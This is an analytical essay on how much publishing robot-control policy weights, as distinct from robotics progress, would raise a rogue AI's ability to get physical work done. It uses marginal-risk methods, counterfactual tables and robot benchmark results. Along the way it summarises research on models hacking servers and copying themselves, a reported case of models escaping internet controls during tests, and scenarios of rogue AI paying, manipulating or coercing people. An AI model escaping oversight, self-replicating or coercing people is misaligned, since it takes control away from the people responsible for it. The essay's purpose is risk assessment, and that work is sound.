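# How much open weights, as distinct from robotics progress, add to a rogue AI's access to robots

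## Why a rogue AI might need robots, and what open weights are

A robot policy is an AI model that turns camera images, readings from a robot's joints and an instruction such as "clear the table" into movements. Each policy used to handle one narrow task, such as climbing stairs or stitching wounds. Since about 2023, companies have been training general policies that follow ordinary language across many tasks. Some developers keep their policies private, and others release them as free downloads. People who study the risks of advanced AI have begun to ask whether an AI system acting outside human control could use such policies to do physical work. Robots are becoming easier for AI to control, and some of the models that control them are available to anyone. Any answer has to treat these two changes separately.

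A developer with a robot-control policy that can find and replace a failed drive in a server rack could provide gated access to it by keeping it on company servers. Customers would open an account, send in their robot's camera images and receive movement commands, and the developer could identify them, log what they do and cut them off. If the developer instead posted the same policy online for free, an AI that had escaped its makers' control could run it on a rented computer without the developer's knowledge. Publication would not make the policy more skilful or add any robots to the world. The openness effect is the AI's gain in access to robots from publication, with the state of robotics held fixed. The progress effect is the gain from better robot control, with openness held fixed. For example, if next year's policies can splice fibre-optic cable and this year's cannot, that improvement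 counts as progress regardless of who has a copy of the policy.

### Weights, policies and motors

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the file, standard software and a computer with enough memory can run the model. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders mostly use the model on the developer's terms. Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. Publishing them is very hard to reverse, because the developer cannot delete the copies on other people's disks.

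Modifying a released model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training it further to suit a particular robot or task. Fine-tuning matters more in robotics than in most of AI because robots differ so much. A policy trained on one arm, with one gripper and one camera angle, may do badly on a different robot until someone trains it on examples from that robot.

The best-known general policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. They are often built from a model that already understands images and text. That model outputs tokens, the word fragments that make up its vocabulary, and engineers reassign some of the least-used tokens to stand for movements. People steer a robot through many tasks by remote control, and the model trains on the recordings until its movement tokens match what the operators did. It keeps some of its earlier general knowledge, so it can often understand instructions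 that were not in the recordings. Other designs add a separate component that handles only movement. A world action model starts from a video model instead, and predicts both what will happen in the scene and which movements to make.

These models control a robot's motors indirectly. The policy outputs numbers, such as a target position for each joint over the next fraction of a second. The robot's controller, a simpler and much faster program, compares each target with the joint's actual position and sets the current to the motors accordingly. As the arm moves, the cameras and joint sensors take new readings, which become the policy's next input. Downloading the weights supplies only the policy. The AI still needs a robot whose controller will accept its commands and some way of deciding what the robot should do. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT could do that planning, and might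 even try to control the robot without a robot policy.

### What an escaped AI needs to keep running

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. It may still be on its developer's computers. An exfiltrated AI is a rogue AI whose weights are on computers the developer does not control. At first it needs only a suitable computer, electricity, a network connection, and a way to pay for these things or steal them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 as the rogue replication threat model, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

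Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) have since tested much of the copying directly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they told models to break into a server with one deliberately easy flaw and set up a working AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both installed a copy of an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre chip, installed copies of itself in 33% of runs. Claude Opus 4, nine months older than Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%. In one demonstration, the Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

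The servers had no real defences, though, and the prompt named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the right chips. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that pushing 100 gigabytes through a company network at every step would be conspicuous.

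Smaller models would be less conspicuous. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published tests of whether such models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected gadgets, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights) could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic warned that small models could be replicating autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, it also said that no fully autonomous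 replicator existed yet.

Each of these copies is on a machine that people house, power and repair. People maintain these machines for their own reasons, so an escaped AI could keep running on them for some time without robots. It would run into trouble if a part failed and nobody replaced it, or if its goals required something that people weren't already going to do.

### The actuation bottleneck

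An AI has no body, so it must get people or machines to act for it. The limit this places on what it can do is called the actuation bottleneck. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a series on neglected areas of AI safety, makes the typical argument that AI today mostly has to act through people to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to go along with them.

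Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that a rogue AI would start with no workers, infrastructure or natural resources under its control. He saw few if any robots that could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who is far more worried than Lee, describes much the same dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AIs without people would need swarms of robots just to stay powered, because the power supply and the buildings around their chips need maintenance. To grow, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power sources. An AI that killed everyone before it could do all this would also destroy itself.

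Opponents of the argument accept that somebody has to do the work but deny that it has to be a robot. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) calls the need for robots a misconception and points to Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who took power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI can get people to act by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They also mention a language model that, without trying to, drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

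AI agents already routinely pay people to do physical tasks, though on a small scale. The startup RentAHuman connects agents with people who will run errands for them, and Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reported in February 2026 that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. When beer ran low at a convention, an agent helping to run the event paid someone to bring more. These jobs are harmless, so they are little evidence of whether strangers would do something that looked dangerous. But much of the upkeep an AI needs, such as swapping a server drive, also looks harmless.

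Lee's best answer concerns larger projects. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still defeat humanity by outnumbering people and commanding more resources. Lee discussed this view in the comments under the essay, imagining an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers and wanted to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. Building a factory on a deserted island would first require a port and an airport. Another commenter objected that warehouse workers already pack whatever the system assigns, so an AI inside the system wouldn't need willing accomplices. This is true of parcels but less convincing for tanks. Lee's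 objection seems strong against a secret army but rather weak against a few racks of servers in a rented room, which look like any other small business from the outside.

How much the bottleneck matters depends on the AI's goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule by subjugating people, without robots, and would need its own robotic infrastructure only to survive without them. Cotra goes almost as far, saying that AIs could plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical jobs, and could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of takeover also leaves room for a human workforce. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines takeover as a situation where AI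 systems pursuing their own goals are in charge as humans are today, and no human could stop them.

### How long AI will need people

In the first half of 2026, the magazine *Asterisk* had Cotra and Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with the mines, factories, power plants and robots behind them, could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

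Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Manufacturers make about 10,000 a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their AI is a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful, and the number of bodies would then matter most. If production doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million a year after a decade. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the force an object needs, and the robots now on sale come nowhere near matching it. Lee is even more concerned about repair, because a robot that has to go back to the factory when its elbow motor wears out after a week is a poor replacement for a human body that can work for decades.

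Lee's evidence is mostly from simpler machines. Six years earlier, he had looked at Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They already worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, which Lee suspects has to do with maintenance and thin margins. One company's history is limited evidence, but it shows that years can pass between building a robot that works and having large numbers of them.

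This disagreement over whether software or hardware limits robots matters for open weights, because a download can supply only the software. If Cotra is right, a good control policy would turn existing robots into workers, so it matters who can get one. If Lee is right, an AI with a free policy would still be controlling robots that wear out quickly and cannot feel what they are holding. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards Cotra's view, as they think software holds today's robots back more than hardware does.

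Lee also raises the problem of knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work, since automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. The first reply seems more likely to hold for chip plants, where automation would earn more, than for the many obscure suppliers they depend on.

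They also discuss a halfway stage that may matter more in practice, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do the physical work while an AI supplies all the expertise. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would not put up with it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and can imagine millions of robots reducing that to thousands. Lee cannot, because the awkward last 1% of each job is scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. The number of people needed matters for judging the risk of takeover, because coercing or recruiting tens of millions is a political project, whereas a few hundred willing helpers would be much easier to find.

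### When robots might become the easier option

In 2026, the founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation for building up research on the safety of AI-controlled robots, judged that a frontier AI would for now certainly find it easier to get people to do something physical than to make a robot do it. Handling objects with any dexterity is still too difficult for robots. General robot policies typically succeed in around 80 to 90% of attempts in controlled tests, so they fail about once every five to ten tries even in familiar settings.

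The institute's founders expect this to change soon, mainly because of money and data. By the middle of 2026, startups developing general robot policies had raised at least $7.9 billion, and companies building humanoids at least another $10.8 billion. Investors are betting that robots at work will generate the training data that robotics has always lacked, and that dexterity will then improve as language models did once they had the internet's text to learn from. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that is consistent with this. The largest models for handling objects train on roughly 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields, so computing power is not limiting them. The founders say only that the bet may pay off. The investment is real, though the founders have some incentive to think the problem urgent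 because they are starting an institute to work on it.

Once robots work well enough, they would give an AI labour that it doesn't have to persuade and that won't go to the police. This worry underlies the robot-army scenarios and the smaller ones that RAND and others have considered. The founders illustrate it with an allegation, now before the courts, that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck. The man gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The founders argue that a robot would have removed the human obstacle. But by their own account, the man went where the AI sent him and the truck didn't come, so a robot would have had nothing to destroy either. A robot helps a rogue AI only to the extent that it can do more than the people the AI could pay, fool or persuade to do the same job, and in 2026 that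 is still not very much.

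## Choose the AI, the task and the world to compare with

A downloadable robot policy helps a rogue AI only if the AI couldn't get the same work done through a company's closed policy or with no robot policy at all. An estimate of how much open weights add therefore has to specify the AI, what it is trying to do, and what the world would look like without the downloads.

### Marginal risk

People debating open language models faced the same problem. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, which is the additional risk from open models compared with closed models, older technology or some other reference point. An open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, for example, but a web search can too, so accurate answers don't show that the model has made an attack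 more likely. Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk was considerable, however, for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and easily bypass its guardrails.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, estimates the risk that already exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. The researchers checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

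In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. OpenAI did compare its open-weight gpt-oss models with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about a model after publishing it.

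Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for human misuse and explicitly left out AI takeover. The natural baseline for a human attacker is the same attacker without AI, but this doesn't work for a rogue AI, because without AI there is no attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no such baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and contrasts these with dangers that AI creates, such as rogue AI.

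One way around the problem is to assume the rogue AI already exists and ask only what it can get robots to do. The analyst holds the AI's money, computers and goals fixed, and compares what it could do with and without robot policies to download. The baseline is everything it could do without them, including paying people, posing as a customer of a closed service, or trying to control robots itself.

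The resulting estimate covers only one step in the chain of events that leads to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates risk by multiplying how often something sets off such a chain, the probability that the whole chain follows, and the harm at the end. Open weights might therefore double an AI's chance of getting a robot to do a job but add little to the overall risk if another step is very unlikely.

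Defences also work differently against a rogue AI. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and want analysts to examine how well the developer's safeguards work. They note that attackers and defenders both use AI to look for flaws in software, so a developer can't easily identify misuse from the request alone. This problem could be worse with robots, because a rogue AI might ask for something as ordinary as fitting a new drive in a server, and the developer would have to notice who was asking.

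### Three AIs in different positions

How much open weights add depends heavily on what the AI can do without downloading them, so a single estimate for "a rogue AI" would leave out most of what matters. Three cases cover much of the range.

AI A is an exfiltrated frontier model with enough computing power to run many copies of itself. It may have the least need for a robot policy. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, working without a robot policy, succeeded in 57.1% of attempts on a simulated test of tabletop robot tasks.

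AI B is an open-weight general-purpose model running unattended on one workstation. Somebody may have started it as an agent and forgotten about it, or another copy may have installed it there, as happened in Air and colleagues' tests. Weaker general-purpose models can be very bad at controlling robots. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), one model completed only 5.2% of the simple tasks in the same test before its robot training. AI B could therefore gain a lot from downloading a robot policy, provided the workstation had enough memory to run both. NVIDIA, which publishes the test's leaderboard, lists about 70 gigabytes of memory for Praxis-1, a recent open policy. NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Edge-Policy needs 9.2 gigabytes but succeeds half as often.

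AI C is a frontier model that is out of control but still inside the systems of its developer or of a robot company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a partial precedent from July 2026, when the company's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of its research infrastructure. No robots were involved. An AI in the same position at a robot company might already be able to reach the company's unpublished policies, and perhaps its robots, in which case publishing the policies would give it little. AI C is also the easiest of the three to shut down, because the company owns the computers it runs on.

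AI B complicates the comparison because it is an open-weight model. It wouldn't exist in a world without any open weights, so comparing with that world would attribute everything it did to openness. A robot company deciding whether to publish a policy doesn't control whether general-purpose models are open. The comparison here therefore holds those models fixed and changes only whether robot policies are open.

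### Three sizes of task

The smallest task is a single errand, such as carrying a box to another room or plugging in one cable. It is natural to measure the AI's chance of completing it. A failed attempt often matters little, because the robot can try again. A policy that succeeds in 46.2% of attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, if the tries were independent and no failure broke anything.

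Upkeep at one site is much harder. Keeping a small server room running for four weeks might take five jobs a day, or 140 in total. A robot with a 90% success rate would fail about 14 of them. It could repeat some of those, but others might leave a broken connector that it couldn't fix. The robot would also need maintenance. The measure for this task is how long the site keeps running without a person stepping in.

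Gated access is also less reliable for long tasks. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each day of noticing something odd and closing the account. An AI would have a 98% chance of keeping its access for a one-day errand, but only a 57% chance of keeping it for four weeks. If the AI had downloaded the policy instead, the developer would have no account to close. Open weights could therefore matter more for upkeep than for errands, but only if the policy is good enough to do the upkeep.

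The largest task is running the mines, factories and power plants that an AI would need to be self-sufficient, a scenario Cotra and Lee debated. A robot that replaces drives can keep existing hardware running, but making more hardware requires the whole supply chain. At this scale, a sensible measure is how many people the AI would still need. An AI with factories and thousands of robots could probably also train its own robot policies, so published ones might no longer matter much.

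### Four worlds

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when two causes of a disease act together. For example, oral contraceptives and a mutation called factor V Leiden each raise the risk of blood clots in the veins. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, describes a layout that shows the effects of two such causes separately and together. The same layout gives four worlds for open weights and better robotics. The percentages below are illustrative estimates of the AI's chance of getting a robot to complete a task.

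| | Gated robot policies only | Open robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier robotics | a = 2.5% | b = 5.0% |
| Current robotics | c = 23.1% | d = 46.2% |

The effects are differences between the cells:

- Openness effect with current robotics = d − c
- Openness effect with earlier robotics = b − a
- Progress effect without open weights = c − a
- Progress effect with open weights = d − b
- Interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

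The open column uses the success rates of π0 (an older policy) and Praxis-1 on *RoboLab* (2026), the simulated test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57.1%. The gated column halves those figures to represent a developer that refuses the AI or cuts it off half the time, which is an invented rate.

On these figures, publication adds 23.1 percentage points with current robotics but only 2.5 with earlier robotics. Robotics progress adds 20.6 points if policies stay gated and 41.2 if they are open. The interaction is 20.6 points. It arises because gating halves a policy's usefulness to the AI if the developer turns the AI away half the time, and that loss is larger for a good policy than for a bad one.

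Publication doubles the AI's chances in both rows, so in relative terms there is no interaction. But doubling a small chance is much less worrying than doubling a large one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An estimate should therefore report the openness effect in percentage points.

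The result depends heavily on the invented assumption that the developer turns the AI away half the time. With current robotics, publication would add 4.6 percentage points to the AI's chance of success if the developer turned it away 10% of the time, and 41.6 points if the developer turned it away 90% of the time. It also matters whether a refusal is permanent. Given three tries at an errand, the AI has a 55% chance of succeeding if the developer makes a new decision each time, with a 50% chance of refusal, but a 42% chance if the first decision applies to all three tries. An AI that has downloaded the weights has an 84% chance in either case.

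### Why the order of counting matters

The AI's chances rise by 43.7 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The share of that rise that comes from open weights depends on which change happens first. If robotics improves and developers then publish their policies, publication adds 23.1 points, or 53% of the rise. If they publish first, it adds only 2.5 points, or 6%. The shares differ because each calculation counts the interaction between the two changes as part of the second one.

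This problem arises whenever people try to explain a difference by changing one thing at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes it in forecasting, where replacing old inputs with new ones in any order accounts for the whole gap, but the order can greatly change each input's share. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a two-factor case in which order has the opposite effect, so that the factor counted first gets all the credit and the other none. This can happen when either factor would have been enough alone. AI A might be an example, because a frontier model that had become good at controlling robots would have little use for a downloaded policy.

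The standard remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. There are only two orders here, so openness gets the average of 2.5 and 23.1 points, which is 12.8 points, or 29% of the rise. Progress gets the other 71%. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another.

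For a developer deciding whether to publish a policy, the relevant figure is the openness effect with current robotics, which is 23.1 points in the example. Robotics will stay at its current level whatever the developer decides. Averaging is a fair way to share out credit for the past, but the 29% doesn't correspond to any choice the developer could make.

The order can also explain why two people disagree about the same table. One says that 53% of the rise would disappear without open weights, and the other says that 94% would disappear without progress in robotics. Both are right, and their shares add up to 147% because both include the interaction.

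### Which world without open weights?

The gated column describes a hypothetical world, which could be defined in several ways. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that a simple choice between open and closed is too crude for general AI models, and the same is true for robots.

In one version of the comparison world, nobody has ever published a robot policy. This is the right comparison for judging how much difference open weights have made so far, but it is hard to imagine in detail because researchers build on each other's released policies, and robotics itself might be less advanced without them.

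A more practical comparison is with a world where developers stop publishing weights now. Nobody can recall earlier releases, so a decision today can affect only the next release.

This can make the effect of a release much smaller. Suppose, again for illustration, that the next policy will succeed 60% of the time, and that its developer would turn the AI away half the time if the policy were gated. If there were no open robot policies, gating would leave the AI with a 30% chance of success, so publication would add 30 percentage points. But an open policy that succeeds 46.2% of the time already exists, and the AI could use it if the developer turned it away. Gating would then leave the AI with a 53.1% chance, so publication would add only 6.9 points.

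The small figure is correct for that one decision, but a developer who looks only at such figures can miss the total. On the same assumptions, publishing the 5.0% policy added 2.5 points, publishing the 46.2% policy added 20.6 and publishing the 60% policy would add 6.9, which together make the 30 points. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call the general problem a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases go unnoticed while they accumulate. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks consider risk relative to competitors' models. Two robot companies that did this could each reason that the other's free policy was nearly as good as its own.

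For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says developers shouldn't decide on an open release by comparing it with their previous one. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds the moral objection that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everybody's lives at risk. These are good reasons not to treat a small marginal effect as permission to publish, but the effect is still worth measuring. An estimate can give the effect of the next release alongside the total for all releases so far, and it should allow for what happens after publication. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, partly because other people will fine-tune it. For example, a robot policy that fails on a particular arm in June may work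 on it by September because somebody has trained it on that arm and posted the result.

Developers could also publish later instead of never. This already happens to some extent with general-purpose models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research finding that open-weight models consistently trail the best proprietary ones by 6 to 12 months. Delaying the 60% policy by a year would keep 6.9 points from the AI during that year but not afterwards. The delay would help if the AI escaped during the year, or if people used the time to secure their robots.

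A developer can keep its weights unpublished and still let customers run the model on their own machines. Runway, which released Praxis-1, offers licences for models that run entirely on a customer's own infrastructure. A developer that sells a robot policy this way can choose its customers, but it may not see what the robots do afterwards. If most closed policies reach customers this way, the gated column overstates how much a rogue AI would lose without a free download.

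## Measure what a downloaded robot policy can do

Open weights can't give a rogue AI any skill that the published policies lack. How skilful those policies seem depends heavily on who chose the tasks. One recent release succeeded in three out of four attempts in its developer's own tests. When university researchers set the tasks and used real robots, the best policy they tried succeeded in about one out of eight.

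### Three policies anyone can download

Runway, best known for AI-generated video, introduced Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026 and put it online on 11 November. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the release includes the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them. The Apache 2.0 licence allows modification and commercial use. A licence is unlikely to deter a rogue AI, but this one also lets other companies host Praxis-1 and publish modified versions, so Runway is no longer the only source.

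Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters. It runs on data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100, on the RTX 5090 gaming card, and on Jetson Thor, a computer that fits on the robot. The gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, less than half of the roughly 70 that NVIDIA lists for Praxis-1, so the card presumably runs a compressed version that may not perform as well.

Praxis-1 is a world action model. It refines random noise, step by step, into a prediction of what the cameras will see next and the movements that go with it. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* explains the appeal of starting from video. A model trained on images and text learns to describe a mug but doesn't learn what happens when a gripper closes on it. Runway found that ordinary web video worked as well for this early training as video of remotely controlled robots. If other developers find the same, the shortage of robot recordings will hold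 new policies back less than it has so far.

A user can fit Praxis-1 to a new robot by fine-tuning all its weights or by using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of extra weights. Runway's partners have adapted the policy to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. Runway also fine-tuned it for Google's RT-1 robot, which was not in its training data, and the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on SimplerEnv, a simulated test. Google's original policy for that robot scored 52.4%, but it dates from 2022.

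π0.5, from the startup Physical Intelligence, is a much smaller VLA, with 3.3 billion parameters, and needs only a little over 8 gigabytes of memory to run. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the download page for one version, describes it as a base model for people to fine-tune. Physical Intelligence held back some parts of the original system, including the one that breaks a job into smaller steps. A rogue AI using π0.5 would have to do that planning itself, which a good general-purpose model could probably manage.

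The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi announced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in July 2026 and released it on 5 August. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that the model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers, then on more than 10,000 hours from several kinds of robot. The company's paper, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), describes tests of versions with 5 billion parameters on four tasks in rooms the models had never seen, with no fine-tuning for the room or the task. A version without the first stage of training succeeded in 26% of attempts, and the version with the most data succeeded in 75%. On tidying shoes, success rose from zero to 75%. The tests didn't measure how the policy would do on an unfamiliar robot.

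Another Chinese company, X Square Robot, reports in its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) that its free policy beat π0.5 by 17.5% on 15 real-robot tasks after fine-tuning. The policy's average score of 60.5% measures progress through each task, so it includes credit for tasks the robot never finished.

### The same 120 tasks for everyone

Each of these companies chose its own tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the policies. RoboLab-120 gives every policy the same 120 tasks, in which one simulated arm moves objects around a table. A simple task is to put a banana in a bowl, and a harder one is to put an apple and an orange on a plate and then the banana in the bowl. A task's difficulty rating is its number of steps plus up to three points for the hardest skill involved, such as turning an object over.

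Many earlier simulated tests were too easy because policies were trained and tested in nearly identical scenes. *RoboLab* avoids this by evaluating policies trained on DROID, a public dataset of recordings of a real robot arm, and using the simulator only for the test. Most policies get ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 attempts in all.

NVIDIA's leaderboard gives the scores and memory figures below, for a selection of the specialised policies.

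| Policy | All tasks | Complex tasks | Memory to run | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 42.4% | 27 GB | Unclear |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 32.4% | 30 GB | Unclear |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | 40.0% | about 70 GB | Yes |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 28.2% | 69 GB | Selected partners only in July 2026 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | 25.3% | 40 GB | Yes |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 13.5% | over 8 GB | Yes |
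| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 24 GB | Yes |
| π0 | 5.0% | 0.0% | over 8 GB | Yes |

The leaderboard doesn't record which policies are downloadable. Runway's announcement said that Praxis-1 outperformed every open-weight VLA, so BiMind v0.5, a higher-scoring VLA, was presumably either closed or not yet on the leaderboard. Lakeside isn't a VLA, so Runway's claim doesn't cover it. If either policy is public, the best open score is a few points higher than Praxis-1's. Two systems run by language models score higher still, at 57.1% and 86.0%.

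Air Street Press' *FLUX 3* reported in July that Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX 3 Action, was offering movement prediction only through selected partners, although it planned to publish the weights of an underlying model. Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action is small. With 1,200 attempts each, chance alone could move either score by about three points.

Praxis-1's biggest improvement over π0.5 is on long jobs. It succeeds about three times as often on complex tasks, but only about one and a half times as often on simple ones. This matters for upkeep because most upkeep jobs have several steps. Vague instructions cut π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%. A rogue AI that can write precise instructions would therefore get more out of the same policy than a person who writes vague ones.

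*RoboLab* compared its scores for four policies with their ratings on RoboArena, a test with real robots. The policies ranked in the same order on both, but the gaps between them matched less closely. RoboLab-120 also covers only rigid objects on a table, and few of its tasks need careful control of force. It leaves out cloth, bags and cables, so its scores don't measure how well a policy could handle the many cables in a server room.

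### Real robots do much worse

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The real tasks use three models of two-armed robot, six tasks per model, and include stacking bowls, packing a backpack and plugging in a charger. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by remote control, and the researchers trained ten policies on them. Each policy had ten attempts at each task, and three judges scored the attempts without knowing which policy controlled the robot.

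π0.5 did best, finishing 12.8% of its attempts. InternVLA-A1 finished 7.2%, Xiaomi's earlier policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, 3.9%, and π0 and GR00T N1.7 1.7% each. The worst policy finished none, and moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely.

Human operators controlling the same robots completed every attempt, so the hardware could do all 18 tasks. This supports Cotra's suspicion that robots' software is a bigger problem than their bodies. The result doesn't address Lee's worry about repairs, because ten attempts at a task are too few to wear out an elbow motor.

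Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. π0.5 stacked the bowls in six attempts out of ten and stood bottles upright in five. None of the ten policies managed to plug in the charger or earned even partial credit for it. An AI might have got some use out of these policies for moving a box, but none for plugging in a cable.

The simulated tasks show some of the reasons policies fail. The best policy finished 8.8% of them, against 76.0% for human operators. In one task, many policies failed to line up a key with its lock but made the inserting motion anyway, as if repeating a memorised sequence. Policies also performed badly in new surroundings. When Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter, π0.5's score, which includes credit for partial progress, fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100.

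These results look hard to reconcile with the 80 to 90% that the Physical AI Safety Institute's founders called typical of controlled tests, most likely because the tasks are different. On RoboDojo's real robots, π0.5's success rate ranged from zero to 60% across tasks, whereas the ten policies' averages ranged only from zero to 12.8%. Someone estimating what a rogue AI could do should therefore look for tests that resemble the exact job rather than rely on a benchmark average.

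Even rankings depend on the choice of tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly topped RoboDojo's leaderboard, although specialised policies were better at precise movements. A recent free policy can also fail a new test completely. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that MolmoAct2, from the research institute Ai2, completed none of 100 trials on the StationeryBench benchmark.

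RoboDojo's published results date from 3 July 2026, before Praxis-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 came out, so 12.8% is probably too low for the best open policy now. If Praxis-1 beat π0.5 on real robots by the same ratio as on RoboLab-120, it would finish about 21% of these tasks. That is a crude guess, because RoboLab-120 predicts the ranking of policies better than the size of the gaps between them.

### Are closed policies ahead?

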